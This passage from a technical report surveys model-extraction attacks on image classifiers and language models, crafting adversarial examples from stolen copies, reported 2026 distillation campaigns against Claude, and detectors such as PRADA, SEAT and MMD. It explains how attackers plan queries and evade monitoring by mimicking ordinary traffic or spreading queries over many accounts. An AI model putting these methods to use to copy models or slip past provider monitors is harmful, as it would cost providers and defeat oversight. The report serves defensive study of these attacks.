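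For ordinary pictures, though, correct labels are enough to give high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues' 200-layer substitute had 95.11% top-5 fidelity to the Instagram-trained target after learning only from ImageNet's labels. Learning from the target's answers to all 1.3 million pictures raised this by about one percentage point, to 96.24%. At Clarifai's price, those answers would cost about $1,560.

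Copies also learn the target's mistakes much less reliably than its correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues measured this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using copies that had the same architecture as their targets and had learned from 45,000 original images. The copies repeated between 95% and 98% of the correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones. Their published scores also show what happened to the other mistakes:

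| Target | Target's mistakes | Copy makes the same mistake | Copy is right | Copy makes a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 824 | 359 (44%) | 325 (39%) | 140 (17%) |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 639 | 135 (21%) | 452 (71%) | 52 (8%) |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 286 | 147 (51%) | 112 (39%) | 27 (9%) |

The copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch corrected more than three times as many of the original's mistakes as it repeated. These corrections make the copy better for a thief but worse for an attacker who wants it to match the original, including its mistakes.

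One likely reason is that the attacker saw few of the target's mistakes. A target is nearly always right about its own training images, so its answers to them reveal little about where it goes wrong on new ones. An 18-layer copy trained on CINIC-10 images, most of which the target had not seen in training, repeated 276 of the target's 639 mistakes, compared with 191 when it learned from original images. However, the CINIC-10 copy was also less accurate, so it may have repeated more of the target's mistakes simply because it made more mistakes overall.

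This puts a practical limit on fidelity. If the target has accuracy a, and the copy repeats a share r of its correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

fidelity = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the target answered 93.61% of inputs correctly. The copy matched 98.44% of those correct answers and 21.13% of the wrong ones, giving a fidelity of about 93.5%. Even if it had matched every correct answer, its fidelity would have been only 95.0%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity, so a more accurate target allows a more faithful copy.

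However, a copy's fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the copy repeats more of the target's wrong answers than it misses correct ones. The ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet repeated 160 wrong answers and missed 141 correct ones, so its fidelity was 91.95%, slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. In Jagielski and colleagues' test on pictures of clothing, copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of images, although accuracy on the task was only about 90%. The attacker in that test knew the complete training set-up, which may have led the copies to make more of the same mistakes as the target.

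### Using the copy to fool the target

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give a wrong answer. The most direct way to find that change uses the model's weights, which a customer of a paid service can't see. An attacker can instead calculate the change on a copy and hope it also works on the target.

Zhao and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

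x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

Here x is the picture, L is the copy's error on it, and ∇ₓL shows how the error changes with each pixel value. The method moves each pixel value up or down by ε, whichever increases the error. The small changes add up. If changing any pixel value by 1 would shift a class score by 0.01, then moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.06, each in the harmful direction, shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.06 × 0.01 ≈ 1.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps.

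The copies in this test took 2,000 queries each, or $2.40 at Clarifai's price. The table gives their fidelity at that budget and the share of altered pictures that the target misclassified:

| Target | Pre-training of the copy | Fidelity | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.09 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Basic autoencoder | 41.27% | 18.44% | 58.61% | 79.40% | 88.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 70.19% | 42.69% | 82.70% | 88.35% | 89.66% |
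| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 76.40% | 43.99% | 82.64% | 88.23% | 89.35% |
| STL-10 | Basic autoencoder | 36.80% | 7.77% | 19.98% | 40.59% | 73.78% |
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 62.39% | 12.39% | 32.02% | 53.01% | 75.16% |
| STL-10 | MoCo | 74.48% | 12.13% | 32.81% | 53.40% | 77.19% |

Against the CIFAR-10 target, the rates level off just below 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Once they level off, even the autoencoder copy, which agrees with the target on only 41% of ordinary pictures, does almost as well as the others.

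With ε at 0.06, attacks built on the SimCLR copy fooled the target 82.70% of the time on CIFAR-10 but about 32% of the time on STL-10, where the attacker did not have the target's own training images. Lower fidelity can't explain this gap, because the MoCo copy of the STL-10 target was more faithful than the SimCLR copy of the CIFAR-10 target. The source of the proxy data may matter, but the two tests also used different targets and images, so they don't isolate its effect.

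These rates count any misclassification as a success, so an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer would succeed less often. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter, for example, gains nothing when the filter wrongly blocks a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on their own targets, not on the commercial filters.

A copy's fidelity on ordinary pictures poorly predicts how often it will agree with the target on altered ones. When Jagielski and colleagues altered pictures of clothing by about 0.1 per pixel to fool the target, their copies' agreement with it fell from 93.4% to 67.1%. Architecture may also matter more for agreement on altered pictures than for fidelity on ordinary ones. Oliynyk and colleagues' survey cites evidence that adversarial examples transfer better when the copy and the target have the same architecture.

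Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed way to measure transfer. The survey lists 12 papers that report it, with maximum changes to the input ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. Many of Oliynyk and colleagues' copies were more faithful than Zhao and colleagues', yet inputs made with them fooled the targets at most 16% of the time. Oliynyk and colleagues used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the copy's answer, so the target still answers correctly if its decision boundary is slightly further away.

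## Language models: using knowledge of the domain

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can write an answer of any length to almost any question. Someone who copies a language model usually wants only its ability in one domain, such as medicine, or one skill, such as writing code. Recovering the model's hidden dimension or last layer provides neither, so the attacker trains a substitute on the model's written answers.

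The substitute is usually a public language model that already produces fluent text and has been trained on a good deal of material about the domain. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 correctly answers 49% of the clinical exam questions in MedQA before any attack. A copy's score therefore means little unless the substitute's score before the attack is also known.

Choosing queries is harder for language models than for image classifiers, because no pool of text comes close to covering the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs of ten tokens. But a language model, unlike an image classifier, can also help the attacker choose queries. For example, a medical chatbot can list the conditions worth asking about.

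### Growing questions from answers

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, start by asking the target a few open-ended questions and collecting the technical terms in its answers. They then ask the target to list only the terms specific to the domain, and keep those that come up again. They put each remaining term into four question templates. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, they ask what it is, what types there are, what it does in the body, and what broader condition it belongs to.

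From this list, the attack sends the question that is hardest for the substitute, as measured by the perplexity of the substitute's own answer. Perplexity is high when the substitute gives low probabilities to the tokens it generates. If it gives every token in its answer to one question a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 1/0.5 = 2. If it gives every token in its answer to another question a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The attack would send the second question first, much as Zhao and colleagues' attack sends the pictures with the highest entropy.

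The attack then uses the target's answers to choose more questions. If the substitute's answer differs too much in meaning from the target's, the attack asks the target to explain the mistake and adds the explanation to the training data. If the target's answer jumps between topics, the attack splits it up and asks a follow-up question about each part. Every so often, the attack groups recent answers by topic and asks about the topic with the fewest answers.

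Li, Yuan and colleagues used ChatGPT-4.1 as the target and a budget of 500 question-answer pairs. The number of queries may have been higher, because the published algorithm counts each round as one query even when it also asks for a correction. They compared the attack with Model Leeching, an older method that sends a fixed list of questions. The table gives the accuracy of copies that started from Llama 3.1:

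| Test | Untrained substitute | Fixed questions | Planned questions | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical exams (MedQA) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 75.5% |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 55.3% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 24.7% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 64.9% |
| Monetary policy (FOMC) | 41.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| Financial headlines (HeadLine) | 78.7% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
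| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 65.9% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| Average | 52.4% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement came from fixed questions, which raised average accuracy by 9.7 points. Planning the questions added another 2.3. With Google's Gemma 2 as the substitute, the figures were 9.0 and 4.0 points. However, the fixed questions came from public collections of medical and economics exam questions, so the attacker who used them already had human-written questions about the domain. The planned attack did slightly better than the fixed questions without using such a collection.

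Planning also saved queries on the clinical exams. The copy reached 59.5% accuracy with 150 questions, compared with 58.1% with 500 fixed questions. The paper claims that this beats the full-budget result of EvoKD, which adapts its questions to the substitute's weaknesses, but the paper's table lists that result as 60.5%.

Li, Yuan and colleagues say that their attacker needs no prior knowledge of the domain, but their published algorithm takes "seed entities" from the target domain as input, which suggests that the attacker at least chose the domain. An attacker could plausibly start without such knowledge if the target were a chatbot that only discusses medicine, because any open-ended question would reveal its subject. ChatGPT-4.1 answers questions about everything, so something must have steered the attack towards medicine or finance.

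### MapSteal: letting the target propose the next question

*MapSteal*, by Li, Zhang and Dong (2026), does not use the substitute's weaknesses to choose questions. In a preliminary test, a substitute answered 179 medical questions wrongly, but got 129 of them right after they were reworded. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the substitute lacks the knowledge.

The attacker begins with a list of questions. MapSteal stores each question as a record with five fields: a subject, an aspect of it, a condition, the information wanted and the kind of decision it serves. Along with each answer, the target model proposes new records that change some of these fields. One starting question was about the symptoms and treatment of appendicitis. It led to questions about treating a patient allergic to penicillin, and then one allergic to both penicillin and another class of antibiotics.

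A program discards duplicates and takes the next question from whichever starting question has had the fewest follow-ups, so that one topic doesn't use up the budget. The substitute trains only after all the answers are in. The budget of 500 for medicine consisted of 40 question-answer pairs collected earlier, 35 starting questions and 425 generated questions.

The target was GPT-4.1, and the substitutes were three sizes of Qwen3.5, a public model from Alibaba. The table gives average accuracy on three tests in each domain:

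| Domain | Weights in substitute | Untrained | Li, Yuan and colleagues' method | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2 billion | 30.9% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 45.2% | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| Medicine | 9 billion | 49.9% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 2 billion | 70.7% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 4 billion | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 9 billion | 77.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

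The two methods differ by less than two points everywhere, but MapSteal costs more because its requests include the record and a list of directions already tried. The medical questions cost $5.10 with MapSteal, compared with $1.31 with the older method.

Most of the gain in the 4-billion-weight substitute's medical accuracy came from the first 40 answers, which raised it from 45.2% to 47.3%. The other 460 raised it only to 48.9%. Starting from one question instead of 35 still gave 48.0%, so in medicine the target could supply most of the directions itself.

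In some other domains, the generated questions lowered accuracy. In computer science, 46 starting questions raised accuracy by 5.57 points, but extending the set to 500 questions lowered it by 0.57. In law, the extension lowered accuracy by 2.35 points compared with the 48 starting questions alone. Li, Zhang and Dong did not have the target's answers checked independently, so they can't tell whether errors in the answers caused the decline. These results suggest that a short list of well-chosen questions can help more than hundreds of generated follow-ups.

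Neither paper trained a substitute on human-written questions with known correct answers for comparison. Shafran and colleagues' tests with true labels showed why this comparison matters for image classifiers. Some of the improvement in the language models may come from learning to answer exam questions in the expected form, which any good set of examples could teach.

### Learning more from each answer

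An attacker can also use fewer queries by changing how the substitute learns. Plain imitation trains the substitute to assign a higher probability to each token in the target's answer. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the target's answer to judge the substitute's own answers.

For each question, the substitute generates two answers. As training moves the substitute towards the target's answer, LoRD checks how the probability of each generated answer has changed. Suppose the first rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the second falls from 0.06 to 0.05. The first evidently has more in common with the target's answer, so LoRD treats it as the better one. If neither generated answer is good enough, LoRD uses the target's answer in place of the better one.

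Before a final rescaling, training minimises

−ln[P(better)/P(worse)] − clip(ln[P(target's)/P(worse)]),

where each P is the probability that the substitute gives to an answer, and the clip function limits the size of the second term. In the example, the first term is −ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ −1.10. If the target's answer has a probability of 0.10, the second term is −ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ −0.69 before clipping. The first term teaches the substitute to prefer the better of its own answers, and the second keeps it from drifting away from the target.

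The target was GPT-3.5-turbo and the substitute was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the untrained substitute was 62.2% accurate. With 64 queries, plain imitation raised this to 76.0% and LoRD to 78.5%, compared with the target's 82.8%. For translation from Finnish, the researchers used 16 queries and measured overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained substitute scored 0.085, plain imitation 0.173, LoRD 0.196 and the target 0.252.

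Liang, Ye and colleagues report that LoRD can reach the point where it stops improving with about 87% fewer queries than plain imitation, a figure that comes from PIQA alone. For example, if plain imitation stopped improving after 1,000 queries, LoRD would stop after about 130. LoRD was also usually more accurate at the same number of queries.

LoRD depends on the substitute's existing abilities, because the substitute has to produce at least one passable answer. Substitutes with fewer than a billion weights sometimes did worse with LoRD than with plain imitation. Knowledge of the subject mattered too. After the attack, a substitute with 30 billion weights translated Russian worse than one with 1.3 billion translated German. Differences between the two translation tests may explain part of that gap, but the researchers suggest that the substitute needs some Russian from its original training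 before it can learn from the target.

### Six attacks with the same models

These results come from different targets, substitutes and tests. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks with the same models and number of queries in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark that also covers defences. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and the substitute was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

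Liu and colleagues measure fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. The share of matching labels wouldn't work because two written answers are almost never identical. They rescale the score so that unrelated texts get about 0 and identical texts get 1. For example, if unrelated texts had a raw score of 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

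With 1,000 queries, the copies had the following average accuracy on six general tests and fidelity on 3,000 separate prompts:

| Attack | How the substitute learns | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | from the target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | from short answers extracted from the target's text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | by comparing its own answers, guided by the target's | 57.41% | 0.289 |
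| SODA | by preferring the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| GAD | by trying to fool a model that tells its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Li, Yuan and colleagues' method | from full answers to questions it generates | 59.10% | 0.349 |

The domain-expansion method had the highest fidelity but was two points less accurate than plain imitation. Model Leeching was almost as accurate as plain imitation but had the lowest fidelity, because its copy learned to give bare answers instead of writing like the target.

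These tests are a poor fit for a method meant to explore one domain. They cover science, mathematics and common sense, and the method expanded three seed questions into 997 others. The researchers also switched off the rule that sends the question with the highest perplexity, so they tested only part of the original attack.

Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the untrained substitute, but their results with 100 queries give a good estimate. Plain imitation goes through the answers once and updates the substitute after every 32, so 100 answers produce only three or four small updates. After these, the substitute had 60.70% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.343, which must be close to its starting scores. By this estimate, 1,000 queries changed plain imitation's accuracy by less than half a point and slightly lowered its fidelity. The domain-expansion method's lead in fidelity, 0.349 against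 0.343, is also tiny. The substitute belongs to the same model family as the target, so it may have had little left to learn about the target's writing style.

More queries often made the copy worse:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.70% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |
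| SODA | 60.86% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| Li, Yuan and colleagues' method | 59.88% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The copy made by plain imitation repeated itself more with 10,000 queries than with 100. About 46% of the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats, up from 12%. The researchers did not tune the size and other settings of the trainable part for each number of queries, so better settings might have prevented some of this repetition.

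A second pair of models gave a different ranking. The target was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, and the substitute, with 7 billion, had not been trained to follow instructions. With 1,000 queries, the domain-expansion method reached 63.34% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.142, compared with 57.62% and −0.019 for plain imitation. The generated questions may not explain this lead, because the method also trained for two passes instead of one, at ten times the learning rate, so its substitute could change much more.

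### The campaigns reported in 2026

Companies have accused competitors of copying language models on a far larger scale. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of sending its model Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described the following campaigns:

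| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, vision, using tools and operating computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and using tools |

The smallest of these campaigns was 300 times the size of the 500-question attacks, and the largest was 26,000 times the size. But Li, Yuan and colleagues wanted a small model to do better on a few multiple-choice tests, while these companies were developing models meant to compete with Claude. Anthropic says some of the requests collected answers to train on, while others produced tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades could serve as the rewards.

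The companies knew beforehand which skills they wanted. According to Anthropic, all three campaigns concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other American companies made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in one campaign, and that OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models.

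On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It says the six had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Their targets included particular domains and skills, such as legal work, mathematics, software engineering and customer-service dialogue. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

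None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. After a White House memo in April made similar claims about companies in China, the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The volume of requests doesn't show how much the companies gained. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) pointed out that distillation is not inherently nefarious and that outside researchers commonly use it on the major companies' models. Some of the requests may have had other purposes. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development as well as for distillation.

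The advisory says that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced its cost, but its summary gives no figures for either. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The queries alone would probably add little to that figure. At roughly one cent per question, the price paid in MapSteal, 150,000 exchanges would cost about $1,500. Longer exchanges would cost more, and DeepSeek may have sent many more requests to other companies' models. Any large saving would have come from avoiding the research needed to produce equally good training data.

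The advisory can't be right, as written, to list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the target's answers, as researchers do with small substitute models. Anthropic presents no such comparison, although it says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

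## Recognising extraction from the queries

Every query passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can look for signs of copying and close the account before the attacker finishes. Zhao and colleagues call detection the most likely countermeasure to attacks like theirs, but they did not test it or any other defence.

### How detectors judge a customer

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer. An honest customer's photographs might give distances of 9, 11, 10, 12 and 8, which cluster around a middle value, as in a bell curve. An attacker who slightly alters photographs and sends both versions might produce distances of 10, 0.5, 11, 0.5 and 9. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from a bell curve.

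SEAT, a detector from 2021, counts the pairs of almost identical queries that a customer sends. It finds them with a network trained to recognise slightly altered versions of the same picture. If honest customers seldom send more than three such pairs in 1,000 queries, a customer who sends 200 looks suspicious.

Newer tests compare a whole batch of queries with ordinary traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use a public language network to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compute a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If s(O, O) is the average similarity between two ordinary queries, s(N, N) that between two queries in the new batch, and s(O, N) that between one of each, the score is

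s(O, O) + s(N, N) − 2 s(O, N).

For an ordinary batch, all three averages are about the same, say 0.3, and the score is about 0. A batch of narrowly focused questions might have an average similarity of 0.5 within the batch and 0.2 to ordinary queries, so its score is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The provider needs no examples of attacks to set the alarm threshold, because Liu, Guo and Dong compare many pairs of ordinary batches and use the value that 95% of the scores fall below.

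*HODA* (2021) describes a detector that compares how hard a customer's queries are to classify with how hard ordinary queries are, and reports a high success rate after only 100 queries. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) track the distribution of each customer's queries. Their detector raised an alarm for all three types of attack query they tried.

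### Detection rates and false alarms

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the batch comparison on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, all of them text, in batches of 1,500. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to text. The table gives the share of ordinary batches that each detector wrongly flagged, and the share of batches it caught when the attacker had sent 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the queries:

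| Detector | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch comparison (MMD) | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Without the adaptation, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest customers and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest customers and 15.0% of attackers, so neither did better than guessing. Both were designed for images, and these figures are weak evidence of how well they work on images. Part of SEAT's improvement came from counting an unusually low number of near-duplicates as suspicious, as well as an unusually high one. In a separate comparison, this change raised its average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2% and its false alarm rate from 7.0% to 13.0%.

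When attackers are rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest customers than attackers. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, five of whom are copying the model, and tests one batch from each. At the rates in the table, the batch comparison would flag all five attackers and about 30 honest customers. PRADA would flag about four attackers and 730 honest customers.

The batch comparison also depends on a clean record of ordinary traffic, but a provider can't be sure that none of its past customers were attackers. When 1% of the record came from attackers, false alarms did not increase, but the detector caught 31.0% of the batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks, down from 59.7%. When 5% of the record came from attackers, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

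### Why natural queries are hard to recognise

All these detectors respond to unusual inputs, which honest customers may also send. An attacker who has pictures or questions like those of ordinary customers is much harder to detect.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the three detectors on two of the attacks in their benchmark, in batches of 50 queries. Plain imitation used questions from a fixed pool, of which 80% were real messages that people had sent to chatbots. The domain-expansion method of Li, Yuan and colleagues generated nearly all of its questions, about half from templates and half as follow-ups. The table gives the number of batches that each detector flagged:

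| Detector | Fixed natural pool | Generated questions | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

Four ordinary batches are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would clear all four about 6% of the time. MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated questions and almost none from the natural pool, so the difference between the two attacks is much clearer.

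Tests on image classifiers led to a similar conclusion. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), whose authors include all four of PRADA's, examines Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the target with public pictures from a different distribution than its training data. A provider can detect this attack by separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution queries, but an attacker who knows the target's task and has enough unlabelled in-distribution data is "virtually undetectable".

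Queries about the right subject can still look unnatural. Liu, Guo and Dong compared the domain-expansion method's medical questions with those of real chatbot users and found this attack among the easier ones to detect. Its templates are probably the reason, because real patients don't ask what type of thing each disease is, one disease after another.

Attackers without natural queries can choose the queries that most resemble ordinary traffic, but this makes the copy worse. When Liu, Guo and Dong tried this in an attack on a film-review classifier, the copy's fidelity fell from 78.3% to about 70%, and the detector still caught every batch in which the attacker had sent at least a tenth of the queries.

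Zhao and colleagues' attack sends unaltered pictures, so PRADA and SEAT would find no altered copies among its queries. But it picks the pictures on which the substitute is least certain, and these are probably harder than a typical customer's. A detector like the one in *HODA* might detect that difference.

### What a small budget hides

The fewer queries an attacker sends, the less evidence the provider has. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a formula that shows how much evidence a provider needs. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries is of some recognisable kind, such as pictures that are hard to classify, and the attacker's share is c. If the provider accepts a probability α of a false alarm, even the best test needs on average about

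ln(1/α) / [c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))]

queries to detect the difference. With α at 1% and p at 20%, the test needs about 44 queries if the attacker's share is 40%, about 620 if it is 25%, and about 15,000 if it is 21%.

Zhao and colleagues used 1,800 queries to copy Clarifai's NSFW filter. That would be more than enough to detect extraction in the first two cases and far too few in the third. Using few queries therefore mainly protects an attacker whose queries already resemble a customer's. Prior knowledge helps the attacker because in-distribution data makes the queries look more ordinary and reduces the number needed.

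Liu, Guo and Dong's detector caught nearly every batch of queries, even batches of only 100, when all the queries came from an attack with distinctive questions. When only 5% of the queries came from the attack, it caught 1.2% of batches of 100 and 74.4% of batches of 1,500.

### A limit from cryptography

Better detectors may catch more attacks, but a theorem from 2023 limits what a defence can guarantee if it relies only on the distribution of a customer's queries. Ideally, such a defence would let honest customers use the model freely and stop everyone else from copying it. If a certain problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient defence of this kind can do both for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can compute.

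The problem is called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits, say the first and the third. For each of many random strings, they announce whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but give the wrong answer 10% of the time. For 1011, the correct answer is "even", because both positions hold a one. If every answer were correct, anyone could find the secret positions by solving linear equations. Cryptographers believe that the errors make finding them impractically slow for long strings. The theorem assumes a strong version of this belief, that the problem can't be solved even by algorithms whose running time grows somewhat more slowly than exponentially.

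The proof uses covert learning, a framework that *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) credits to Canetti and Karchmer. A covert learner disguises its queries so that an efficient observer can't distinguish them from harmless ones, but the learner can still use the answers. The attack in the proof fixes all its queries in advance and works against any defence of this type.

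The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attack, but a detector can still catch the attacks people actually use. It doesn't show that a practical covert attack exists against a large image classifier. Providers can also accept some inconvenience to honest customers, alter the answers, or use evidence other than the queries.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would only force attackers to send queries like those of honest customers. The model would then be safe only if nobody could copy it using ordinary examples. Shafran and colleagues' attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using half of the target's own training images.

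### Accounts, payments and volume

Providers can also see who is sending the queries. Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies to identify who was behind the campaigns it reported in February. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic has also built classifiers to recognise extraction, but its announcement does not include their detection or false-alarm rates.

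This kind of evidence works even when the queries look natural, and it lets the provider treat many small accounts as one large one. In the example where a test needs about 620 queries, the provider would miss 40 accounts with 50 queries each if it judged them separately, but linking them gives it 2,000 queries to test.

Attackers can try to stop a provider from linking their queries. Anthropic describes resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace any account it bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests.

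Khilar studied what a provider can do when it can't link the accounts, using real chatbot conversations and simulated campaigns of 50 accounts. The study's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. In the final test, on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it, versions of the monitor caught campaigns that used a public set of mathematics questions in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns.

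Those campaigns made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation, far more than a large provider would face. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Honest customers can also trigger false alarms when they use several accounts. One version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of the earlier weeks when a simulated customer tested the model on a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts.

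Khilar shows that this overlap limits every monitor that sees only the queries. If honest groups show exactly the same pattern as the campaign in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 10%, that is at most one week in ten.

Linking accounts and monitoring queries work better together. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's monitor identified 96% to 100% of the total, though the test used ideal thresholds and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

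Some large campaigns can be recognised by their query volume. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July from over 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. Khilar adds that these accounts all used one fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to link them.

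A company can avoid both signals by forwarding its own customers' questions to the target and training on the answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did this. Khilar notes that one such operation sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Because the questions come from real users, a monitor that checks only the queries may find nothing unusual. Payment and network records may then be the only evidence.

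Account records do little to help a provider recognise a small attack. One account could easily send all the queries that Zhao and colleagues needed to copy Clarifai's NSFW filter. The provider would have no second account to link it to, and many honest customers send that many pictures. The provider may have the attacker's name and payment card on file, but it can't tell which of its small customers is the attacker.

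## Limiting, altering and tracing the answers

A provider that can't identify the attacker among its small customers can still alter the answers it sends to all of them. But Shafran and colleagues conclude that no defence stops an attacker who can draw every query from the target's own distribution, unless the defence also spoils honest customers' answers.

### Returning less

The mildest measure is to round the scores. In the earlier logistic regression example, the service returned 0.731, 0.953 and 0.5, and the attacker solved for a constant of 1 and weights of 2 and −1. If the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker still gets estimates of 0.99, 1.95 and −0.99. Rounding to one decimal breaks the calculation, because 0.953 becomes 1.0 and the logarithm of 1/0 is infinite. The attacker would then need inputs with less extreme probabilities, and many of them to average out the rounding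 errors.

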